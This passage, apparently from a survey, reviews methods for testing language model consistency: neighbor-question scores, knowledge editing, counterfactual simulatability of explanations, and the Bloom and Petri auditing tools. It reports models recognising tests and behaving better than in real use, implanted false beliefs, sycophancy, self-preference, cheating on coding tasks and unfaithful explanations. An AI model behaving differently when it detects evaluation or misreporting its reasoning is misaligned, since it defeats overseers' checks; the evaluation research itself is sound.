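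*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that named Belfast in every sample and once added that the city was in Waldo County. When asked separately whether Belfast was in Waldo County, it answered no. Those two answers contradict each other without any further premise. A wrong answer about whether Belfast is on the coast would only have shown a gap in the model's knowledge of geography. An evaluator who counts both mistakes as inconsistency is partly measuring how much the model knows about Belfast.

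### The same words in knowledge editing

Knowledge editing techniques change a particular fact in a trained model, usually by altering some of its weights. Researchers in this field also use the term "neighborhood", but in a narrower sense. If an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the scope of the edit is the set of inputs whose answers should change as a result.

| Question after the edit | Desired answer | What it measures |
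|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | Efficacy score |
| Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | Paraphrase score |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris | Neighborhood score |
| In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy | Ripple effects |

The neighborhood score covers nearby prompts outside the edit's scope, whose answers should not change. It is a kind of invariance test, but it compares two versions of a model on one input, while the tests in earlier sections compare one model on two inputs. A question that follows from the edited fact, such as the one about the country, is not part of this "neighborhood", although it is a neighbor in the wider sense.

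*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports all three scores for models after thousands of edits. It notes that a high neighborhood score can arise trivially. If an edit fails completely, the model still places the Louvre in Paris, so the neighborhood score means little unless the efficacy score is also high.

Ripple effects are the facts that should change along with the edit, and identifying them also requires background premises. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, give the example of teaching a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The edit doesn't determine whether the length of a year changes too or something else keeps it the same. They therefore wrote, for each false fact, a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, and used that description to decide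 what else should follow.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts in a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters and asked it indirect questions. For instance, after teaching it that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had it write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. When they implanted the facts by editing the weights directly, the model mostly failed these tests. When they stated the false fact in the prompt, the model applied it to the indirect questions but often abandoned it when challenged. When they trained the model on thousands of artificial documents that assumed the fact, it usually held to the fact in both the indirect questions and the challenges, except for the most implausible facts. A direct question about baking temperature, or a paraphrase of one, would not have revealed much of the difference between these methods.

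### Neighbor-Consistency Belief

Xu and colleagues turned the idea of surrounding a fact with questions into a single number. Their Neighbor-Consistency Belief score (NCB) is

NCB = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of samples in which the model answers the target question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for m neighbors. The second factor is the geometric mean of the neighbors' success rates. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each target question and ten to each neighbor.

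Suppose the model always gets the target right and answers four neighbors correctly at rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The score is

1.0 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8)^(1/4) = 0.2592^(1/4) ≈ 0.71.

An ordinary average of the four rates would be 0.75. The geometric mean gives more weight to weak neighbors, and a single neighbor at zero makes the score zero. This can happen by accident, because a neighbor that the model gets right 10% of the time has about a one in three chance of producing no correct answers in ten samples.

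Despite its name, the score measures accuracy on the neighbors, not consistency. It requires an answer key, and a model with coherent but false beliefs about pigs would score badly.

The dataset has 2,000 facts with an average of 7.84 neighbors each. A language model wrote three kinds of neighbor. "Entity prerequisites" ask about an attribute of the correct answer, such as a person's profession. "Logical implications" ask about something that should be true given the answer. "Thematic associations" are multiple-choice questions that distinguish the answer from similar alternatives. Entity prerequisites aren't always prerequisites in the logical sense, because a person's profession may have nothing to do with the target fact. The formula also treats every neighbor alike, so denying a strict consequence counts no more than missing a loosely related detail.

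Several automatic checks and a vote of three experts screened the neighbors, but some of the neighbors that passed are still doubtful. One target question asks which queen co-founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii, and the model correctly named Queen Emma. It then answered "no" to "Is Emma remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii?" This counted as a failure, but the question leaves out her title and calls her the founder, though she was a co-founder. The "no" is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to connect her with the hospital.

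#### Do high scores predict resistance to pressure?

Xu and colleagues motivate the NCB score with a pilot study. They took 995 questions that one Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, then showed the model made-up answers attributed to other AI agents, all supporting the same wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. This shows that repeating a question can't reveal how easily a model will abandon a correct answer. The pilot didn't use the NCB score, so it doesn't show that neighboring questions can reveal this.

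The main experiment did. For each of four models, the researchers took the facts that it had answered correctly in all 30 samples and ranked them by NCB. They then compared the top 35% with the bottom 35% under two kinds of misleading context. One contained answers or remarks from other agents, and the other contained claims attributed to sources such as newspapers or academic papers. The table shows how far accuracy fell:

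| Model | Other agents: high NCB | Other agents: low NCB | Cited sources: high NCB | Cited sources: low NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3 | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo2 | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

The direction is the same in every comparison, with 161 to 250 facts in each group, so the score does predict something, but it is less clear what the score reflects. Xu and colleagues think a high score indicates a structured belief and a low score indicates an isolated, memorized fact. But they also found that high-scoring facts were easier and better known, typically rating about 7 on a 10-point popularity scale, compared with about 4 for low-scoring facts. A model's answers about well-known facts may be more stable simply because those facts appeared more often in training, which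 would also help it answer the neighboring questions.

Choosing only facts with 30 correct answers out of 30 doesn't remove differences in confidence either. A model that answers correctly 97% of the time has a 40% chance of getting all 30 right. Some low-scoring facts may therefore have been less certain from the start.

#### The independence assumptions

The researchers derive their score from Bayes' rule. They suppose that a model is in either a structured or an unstructured state with respect to a fact, and ask how strongly correct answers on the neighbors favor the structured state. They multiply the neighbors' success rates, which requires assuming that success on one neighbor is independent of success on another within each state. They argue that asking each question in a separate prompt approximately satisfies this assumption.

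Separate prompts stop one answer from influencing the next, but the same weights produce all the answers. A model is likely to get several questions about Queen Emma wrong if it confuses her with someone else, and several right if she is famous.

Suppose each neighbor has a 90% chance of a correct answer in the structured state and a 50% chance in the unstructured state, the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question. If eight neighbors are independent, eight correct answers favor the structured state by (0.9/0.5)⁸, or about 110 to 1. If they overlap so much that they carry only as much information as two independent questions, the ratio is (0.9/0.5)², or about 3 to 1. When the researchers kept only 20% of the neighbors, the high-scoring group still did better, which would be expected if the neighbors largely measured the same thing.

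The exponent 1/m causes a separate problem. It makes scores comparable between facts with different numbers of neighbors, but it also removes the amount of evidence from the score. Two correct neighbors out of two give the same score as eight out of eight, although in the derivation eight are much stronger evidence. These problems don't change the results in the table, which don't depend on the derivation, but they do make the score an unreliable measure of how probable a structured belief is.

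*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) controls for confidence more directly. The researchers consider the other statements a model doesn't reject, and define a belief's stability as the share of them given which the belief's probability stays above a threshold. They estimate these probabilities from the model's internal representations. They then compared beliefs that the model held about equally strongly on their own. The less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the 36 combinations of model and subject area. This supports the view that a belief's surroundings matter beyond its own strength. But the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, and the researchers acknowledge that features of the statements themselves could explain this.

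### Whether one belief explains many answers

All this work assumes that a model's answers come from something like an underlying belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests this assumption by predicting some of a model's answers from others. It uses 16 questions about the same unknown, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or which player in a game is secretly the werewolf, and represents the model's belief in each case as a single number between 0 and 1. For highly capable models, predictions from this number ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. Adding a second number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

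The capable models also responded similarly when the researchers presented the same decision in different ways. Acting whenever the probability exceeds one third is equivalent to accepting a bet that pays 2 to 1, and to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet.

These results are compatible with the frequent violations in forecasting because the two kinds of test measure different things. A model can have a stable belief but report it inaccurately. For example, a forecaster who adds 5 points to every probability would report a 45% chance as 50% and its negation as 60% instead of 55%. One underlying number predicts both answers perfectly, but they fail the negation check because they add up to 110%.

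The same study found that a belief can reflect a single run more than the model itself. The researchers had two models reason about each case several times and give probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between these pieces of reasoning. This helps explain why answers contradict each other more across conversations than within one.

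The 16 questions all concern one unknown, so the study provides little evidence about whether a belief about a railroad agrees with a belief about a county. NCB covers different facts but counts only true answers. The facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted in models show why truth and coherence need separate scores. A model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F used that false temperature across many tasks. This behavior was coherent, but a test that counts only true answers would mark all of it wrong. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law was less coherent. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Two evaluators who each used only one of these tasks would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model believed the law.

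## Follow-up questions written by a language model

To test the explanation "all birds can fly", someone has to think to ask about a flightless bird, such as a penguin. Testing thousands of explanations this way takes more questions than people can write, so researchers have language models write them. The model writing the questions starts from either an explanation the target model gave or a short description of a behavior that worries the evaluator.

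### Predicting a model from its explanation

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets someone predict, or "simulate", a model's answers to other questions. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a test in which a question counts as a neighbor only if the explanation implies an answer to it. The follow-up question doesn't have to be an edited version of the seed, so "counterfactual" has a looser meaning here than in tests that change one fact.

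In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim, people there don't often eat pork, and a BLT contains bacon. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no". The explanation was coherent but gave the reader a wrong idea of how the model would answer.

The procedure has four steps:

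1. The target model answers a seed question and explains its answer. The seeds came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, and from SHP, where the model picks the reply that people preferred.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write follow-up questions that the explanation should help answer. Chen and colleagues used ten per explanation for StrategyQA and six for SHP.
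3. A judge reads the seed, the answer and the explanation, and decides which answer to each follow-up they imply. If they imply none, the follow-up is "unsimulatable" and drops out.
4. The target model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the judge's predictions.

The third step filters and predicts in a single judgment, and people can disagree about it. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some annotators thought the explanation implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, because it gave no lifespan for either animal.

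To reduce such disagreements, the researchers told annotators to ask whether the explanation entails an answer. Annotators had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and could fill gaps with common knowledge. Under these rules, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, although the follow-up also tests whether the model knows that pigs are omnivores.

Let C* be the set of follow-ups that survive the filter, h(x′) the judge's prediction for question x′, and f(x′) the target model's actual answer. The two scores are

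precision = (number of x′ in C* for which h(x′) = f(x′)) / (number of questions in C*),

generality = 1 − (average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different questions in C*),

where α measures how similar two questions are. If six of ten follow-ups survive and the model answers five of them as predicted, precision is 5/6, or about 83%. The four discarded questions don't affect it.

Generality is meant to be higher for explanations that apply to a wider range of questions. Chen and colleagues calculated it with three similarity measures: overlap in word sequences, closeness of embeddings, and Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of different words across both, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three such words, so their similarity is 1/3 and their generality is 2/3. Adding "Do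 emus travel by air?" raises generality to 8/9 because it shares no words with the other two, even though all three questions test the same rule on flightless birds. The score can therefore rise when a new question tests the same rule in different words, which is the usual weakness of similarity measures. It also depends on how varied the generator's questions are, as well as on the explanation.

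#### How well the steps worked

The two generators produced about equally diverse questions on their own. Mixing their questions increased diversity by 12% on average across the three measures, so questions from different generators must usually have differed more than questions from the same generator.

Many questions failed the filter. On StrategyQA, 52.7% of GPT-3.5's questions passed, as did 56.1% of GPT-4's and 58.7% of the mixed set. On SHP, 78.5% of the mixed set passed. A high pass rate doesn't guarantee a good set. Polyjuice, an older program that edits the seed question without using the explanation, had a pass rate of 55.9% on StrategyQA, but its questions were much more alike.

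Even with the entailment rule, annotators agreed only modestly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.504 on StrategyQA and 0.265 on SHP. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another (0.486 on StrategyQA and 0.296 on SHP), so the researchers used it in place of human judges on SHP. Matching human agreement on SHP is weak evidence that GPT-4 judges well, because people often disagreed on that dataset. A prediction may also fail because the judge misread what the explanation implied.

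The scores can still detect a very bad explanation. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible the 2023 models' explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. The correlation between these ratings and precision was only 0.012, although different people's ratings correlated at 0.388 with one another. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

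### Does the explanation help?

Precision doesn't show whether the explanation helped, because a judge might have predicted the same answers without it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had judges predict a model's answers first without its explanation and then with it. The value of the explanation is

Δ = (accuracy with the explanation) − (accuracy without it).

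They compared seven ways of making follow-ups from StrategyQA questions. Three used language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The other four made controlled changes, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, such as being relevant and giving the right amount of information:

| Change | Seed question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical substitution | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? |
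| Scalar adjustment | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
| Contextualization | Is this animal a good pet? | Given that it is a large wild tiger, is this animal a good pet? |
| Presupposition flip | Did the king of France visit Berlin? | If France had a president instead of a king, would the president visit Berlin? |

None of the seven methods used the explanation to choose the questions. The language models saw only the seed question and its answer, and had to write a follow-up whose answer they could guess from these. This notion of relatedness differs from Chen and colleagues', and it may favor questions that a judge can answer without any explanation.

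Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, served as judges. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 31 points on average and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15. The best method depended on the judge. Lexical substitution produced the largest gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo in four of six combinations of target model and explanation type. With GPT-4.1, scalar adjustment was among the best methods, while contextualization lost most of its value because GPT-4.1 already predicted 62.7% of the answers to contextualized questions without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

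No method did best in every case, and the exact ranking deserves little weight because some of the published figures for lexical substitution are impossible. In one condition, the weaker judge is reported as attempting 33% of the questions but answering 36% of all the questions correctly.

Much of the gain came from judges attempting more questions. They could decline to predict, and Hong and Roth counted that as an error. When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged GPT-4's step-by-step explanations on follow-ups that GPT-4 had written, its overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%. The share of questions it attempted rose from 56.6% to 91.4%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%.

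Explanations helped people much less. Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers and required them to guess every time. The volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers' accuracy varied far more between methods. Without explanations, they were right 46–58% of the time on questions written by language models, about the same as guessing. They were right 76–82% of the time on three of the controlled changes, but only 36% on presupposition flips. Several volunteers wrote that when a follow-up was nearly the same as the seed, they expected the same answer. That expectation is often right after a small edit, so the explanation adds little.

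Model judges were also poor substitutes for people in this experiment. They matched the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would match 50% of the time. Gains measured with a model judge are therefore weak evidence that people would benefit.

### When the answer is free text

People can predict a yes-or-no answer but not the exact wording of a summary, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, had a model split each explanation into small pieces of information. A follow-up input counts as simulatable only if it contains every piece, and precision is the share of those pieces that appear in the model's output for that input. Suppose a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a quotation and the number of people affected. If a new article contains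 all three but the model's summary leaves out the quotation, precision is 2/3.

In the part of the study with human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanations and the follow-up questions. For news summaries, 74 of its 76 follow-ups were simulatable, and precision was between 0.81 and 0.89. For medical advice, only 52 of 90 were simulatable, and precision was between 0.51 and 0.59.

The medical explanations were harder to test. A follow-up had to repeat every listed symptom and detail, and GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. The news explanations applied more widely partly because Limpijankit and colleagues told the model to keep them abstract and free of details about the article. Almost any summary would also satisfy an explanation that says to include the key event. The study didn't measure how well people could predict the outputs without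 the explanations.

### Training on the follow-ups

If good explanations make a model predictable, developers can reward models for giving them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model's written reasoning when it helped a second model predict the first model's answer to a related question. They did this separately for two kinds of related question.

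The first kind came from planting a cue in the seed, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors one answer. The related question was the seed without the cue. A judge read the reasoning and had to work out whether the cue had changed the answer. Training improved the judge's score by about 35 points. The score combines how often the judge detected real influence with how often it avoided seeing influence that wasn't there.

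For the second kind, a language model wrote questions about similar topics, for example by replacing "most" with "least". Hase and Potts kept only the questions that the target model and the judge answered differently, so the judge couldn't succeed by assuming the target would agree with it. Training improved the judge's predictions by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, predictions improved about as much for a judge that never saw the reasoning, so on those datasets the model's answers had become more predictable without its reasoning becoming more informative.

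The reasoning did improve on two datasets. Seeing it raised the judge's accuracy by 1.5 points on each before training, and by 2.4 points on one and 3 on the other afterwards. These small gains are similar to the 2-point gain among Hong and Roth's volunteers, who also had to answer every question.

Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two kinds of question. A model that has learned to admit when a planted cue changed its answer may therefore be no easier to predict on other related questions, and an evaluator who tests only with cues would miss this.

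### Starting from a description of a behavior

An evaluator may have a concern but no seed question. For example, they may want to know whether a model encourages users' delusions, which can happen in many different conversations. Automated auditing tools start from a short description of the behavior and have a model expand it into scenarios. The neighborhood is then the set of situations that give the target model a realistic opportunity to show the behavior.

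Anthropic developed two such tools, Petri and Bloom. In both, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the results of any tools that the target model calls. A judge then scores each conversation separately, so neither tool depends on comparing answers. A bad score therefore doesn't prove an error the way a violated relation does, and it is only as reliable as the judge.

#### Bloom: many scenarios for one behavior

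*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage process. A model first reads the description of the behavior, along with any example conversations, and writes a fuller account. It then invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user and instructions for the target model. The auditor carries out each scenario, and the judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the behavior appeared. The main result is the elicitation rate, usually the share of conversations that score at least 7.

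Bloom's configuration file contains the description, the examples and settings such as the choice of models and the length of the conversation. The scenarios and conversations differ each time, even when this file stays fixed, so Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to report the configuration with every result.

The configuration also controls how closely related the scenarios are. In the original version, a diversity setting of 0.2 for 50 tests meant ten scenarios, each with four altered versions. The current version, which Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* documents, uses named variations. "Noise" changes a trivial detail, such as the user's name, and "emotional pressure" adds urgency or desperation. Five scenarios, each run once unchanged and once with each variation, make 15 tests.

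These variations resemble the controlled comparisons used for counterfactual edits, where emotional pressure is the targeted edit and noise can serve as the baseline. But only the written scenario is controlled, because the auditor improvises the conversation. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, scores varied a lot between runs for scenarios with middling averages. An evaluator who ran each version once could easily mistake that variation for an effect of emotional pressure. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is a poor choice when two tests must differ by exactly one word, although users can keep the prompts fixed for tests with a single question and reply.

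To check that Bloom detects real differences, the researchers instructed models to show ten unusual behaviors, such as flattery or escalating enthusiasm. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong, deliberate differences, but the test doesn't show how well Bloom detects subtle ones.

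Results can also depend on the configuration. When Gupta and colleagues measured how much four Claude models favored themselves, the ranking changed considerably with the amount of reasoning they allowed the auditor. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree, was 0.38, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration. Results also depend on which model writes the scenarios, since some models wrote more politically slanted questions than others.

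#### Petri: many behaviors from a list of scenarios

Petri starts from an instruction that describes a scenario, often in just a paragraph. One example in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* is about a user in a manic episode. The auditor model invents the user, writes the target model's instructions and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns. A judge then scores the result on up to 38 dimensions, including sycophancy and whether the target appears to detect that it is being tested. The built-in collection has more than 170 scenario instructions. Petri keeps these and the scoring dimensions fixed, and the auditor chooses the details.

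The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach if the target resists. This makes Petri good at finding failures, but, as with searches for damaging paraphrases, the failure rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would see them. Bloom turns this backtracking off by default. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover behaviors and Bloom to measure how common they are.

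Comparisons between models are more informative than Petri's absolute scores. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) points out that an average score depends on how many of the instructions could plausibly bring out the behavior, and that number is largely arbitrary. Adding 50 scenarios unrelated to deception would lower a model's average deception score without changing the model.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. With version 3, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, partly so that others would see the results as neutral. That version integrates Bloom and lets users adjust the auditor and the target separately.

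#### Removing unrealistic scenarios

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so both tools need ways to deal with unrealistic scenarios. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each message from the auditor and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible, so the target model sees only approved messages. Anthropic also added concrete background to many of the instructions so that the auditor had less to invent. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test fell by a median of 47.3%. It fell by 37.2% with the classifier alone and by 21.7% with the new instructions alone.

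Greater realism also made the results harder to interpret. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when the researchers read the conversations, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among ordinary material. Those models might still misbehave if they noticed the opportunity.

The classifier is now off by default in both tools. Bloom users can read the generated scenarios and delete unrealistic ones before running the rest. They can also discard finished conversations that the judge rates as unrealistic or invalid, or in which the target recognized the test. Gupta and colleagues found that discarding such conversations slightly raised the elicitation rate for self-preference.

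Deleting scenarios before testing is safer for comparing models than discarding conversations that show awareness of the test. Different models may show this awareness in different scenarios, so discarding those conversations can leave each model with a different set of scenarios. If one model shows awareness in the most tempting scenarios, it will be scored mainly on the milder ones.

Evaluators can also make the scenarios more realistic from the start. Dish, an add-on to Petri, runs the target with the instructions and software it would have in real use. In a related experiment on coding tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, Anthropic gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code, and the share of realism comparisons its conversations won rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. For very high-stakes or implausible scenarios, the main problem was the task itself, which realistic instructions, tools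 and code can't fix. Making the task more ordinary may remove the temptation the evaluator wanted to test.

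## Neighbors taken from recorded data

An evaluator can look for related inputs in existing data instead of writing them. A hospital's records may include two patients who differ only in age and blood pressure. The evaluator can ask a model to diagnose both, using one patient as the seed and the other as the neighbor. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built neighborhoods this way in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to test whether models' explanations help predict their other answers.

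### Three objections to earlier neighborhoods

Mayne and colleagues turned to recorded cases because they saw three problems with earlier neighborhoods.

Many tests change too little of the input, usually a single feature at a time. Suppose a model predicts heart disease only for patients who are over 50 and also get chest pain during exercise. If the seed input is a 45-year-old without such pain, changing either feature alone leaves the prediction at "no". Only a neighbor with both changes can show how the model combines the two features.

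Edits can also make a record contradict itself. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier one-feature method to the record of a breast cancer patient in her sixties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. The method changed only her age, to 30–39, so the edited record described a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

The last problem is that a neighbor can be so distant that it tests outside knowledge. In an example from Chen and colleagues' work on follow-up questions, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain that the hummingbird is heavier. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a judge has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

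Larger changes can test more complicated rules but depend more on outside knowledge, so the evaluator has to choose how far a neighbor may be from the seed.

### Building a neighborhood from a table

Mayne and colleagues measure closeness by Hamming distance, which is the number of features on which two records differ. The neighborhood of a record x contains other records x′ from the same table for which

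d(x, x′) = (number of features j with xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ) ≤ 2.

Exact numbers rarely match, so the researchers first sort them into bins. For heart patients, the age bins are under 40, 40–50, 50–60 and over 60. The table shows two made-up patients in this format, whose other features are identical:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Different after binning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 48 | 52 | Yes |
| Chest pain during exercise | No | Yes | Yes |
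| Cholesterol (mg/dL) | 182 | 195 | No, both normal |
| Resting blood pressure | 112 | 118 | No, both normal |

The raw records differ in four places, but the binned records differ in two, so the two patients are neighbors. A template then turns each record into a short description for the target model.

Suppose the model answers that patient A doesn't have heart disease and gives the absence of pain during exercise as its main reason. A judge with this explanation can guess that the model will answer "yes" for patient B. Without it, the judge has to guess which of the two differences affects the model's answer, if either does.

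The researchers also balance the true labels. For each seed, they alternately add neighbors with the same recorded outcome and with the opposite one, up to a group of ten records. They skip the seed if it has too few neighbors or if the group is too unbalanced. Without this balance, a judge might score well by always predicting that the answer stays the same. But balanced labels don't guarantee that the target model's answers vary, because the model is often wrong. On the heart records, accuracy ranged from about 48% to 61%.

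### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Like Hong and Roth, Mayne and colleagues compare judges' accuracy with and without the explanation, but they divide the difference by the largest improvement that was possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The Normalized Simulatability Gain is the fraction of errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. A rise from 90% to 93% gives a similar gain of 30%, although accuracy increases by only 3 points. If explanations lower accuracy from 70% to 61%, the gain is −30%.

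The judges predict what the model will answer, right or wrong, so the formula doesn't use the correct answers. A model that follows a bad rule can still score well if its explanation describes the rule accurately.

### What the experiment found

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Five other models or copies of the tested ones served as judges. Across the tested models, the gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Beyond a modest size, larger models didn't reliably score higher.

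This is good evidence that explanations help model judges, but the size of the gain depends on the judge. The published accuracies imply a gain of about 33–36% for the three weaker judges and 23–24% for the two stronger ones. Part of the gain came from correcting the judges' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12–20%.

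The gain also doesn't show that a model is reporting its own reasoning. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the seed. Among the top three models in each family, these replacements produced 88–95% of the original gain. So most of the benefit must come from information another model could also supply, such as which features usually matter.

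The remaining advantage for self-explanations was small but consistent, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there less than three years, while Sonnet's emphasized her low pay and junior position for her age and education. The neighbor had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. Using each model's own explanation, all five judges correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would change its answer for the neighbor and Sonnet would not. When the explanations were swapped, all five were wrong about both models.

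#### Misleading explanations

Roughly 5–15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five judges predicted the wrong answer after reading them. Asked about a car with failed brakes, GPT-5.2 chose to continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, rather than swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. Its explanation was that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

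This example is convincing because the stated principle applies equally to both versions. The overall percentage is harder to interpret because it counts every case where all the judges were wrong with the explanation, including any where they would have been wrong without it. Some errors also occur because the target model gives different answers on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, even a judge who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a gain of only 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% the researchers measured.

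#### Differences between datasets

The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes records and only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Some models had negative gains on the dilemmas, including −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. An evaluator who tested only medical questions would have rated these explanations much more highly.

One possible reason is that models describe their reasoning less faithfully on ethical questions. Another is that the dilemmas use a different kind of neighbor. The dilemmas have no table of recorded features, so the researchers generated 15,000 scenarios with a program and paired those that had the same types of people in different numbers. The employee dataset is also synthetic, so five of the seven datasets contain collected records.

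In a further experiment, Mayne and colleagues had a language model write neighbors for BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and told it to keep them possible. The gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. The drop could come from the change of subject or from using written neighbors instead of recorded ones. Comparing written and recorded neighbors for the diabetes records would help separate the two explanations.

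### How good is this notion of closeness?

When the researchers raised the maximum permitted distance from 1 to 3 and then to 5 for one model, the gain fell each time. They take this to mean that an explanation describes how the model decides near the seed and becomes less useful further away. That is plausible, but because the gain depends on the maximum distance, gains measured with different maximums aren't comparable. A limit of 2 is a compromise that allows some combined changes while keeping the explanation relevant.

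Hamming distance also counts every feature equally. In the breast cancer data, moving a tumor from the left breast to the right counts as much as changing its degree of malignancy. Changing a patient's age from under 40 to over 60 counts the same as changing it from 49 to 51. Weights could correct this, but someone would have to choose them for the task, as with any distance.

The number of close pairs found in recorded data depends heavily on how wide the bins are. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, looked for pairs of records with different outcomes that differed in at most two features. In nearly all of 20 standard datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs with different outcomes were this close. Among 303 heart patients from Cleveland, the share rounded to 0%. Keane and Smyth required exact matches, but close pairs usually remained very rare even when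 values within 1% of each other counted as equal. Wide bins produce more close pairs by treating different values as the same, which can hide differences a doctor might care about.

Even with bins, a patient with a rare combination of conditions has few close neighbors, so the method skips her, although a model may be especially likely to fail on her. The balance rule can also remove patients if almost everyone similar to them had the same outcome. The researchers delete duplicates after binning, so a combination shared by a thousand people counts the same as one that occurs once. As a result, the neighbors are realistic, but their frequencies don't match those in the population.

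Requiring a recorded example can exclude possible cases as well as impossible ones. Mayne and colleagues criticize an edit for producing an executive who earns less than $3,000 a month, a combination that doesn't occur in the data. But such executives can exist, and an evaluator may want to know how a model treats them.

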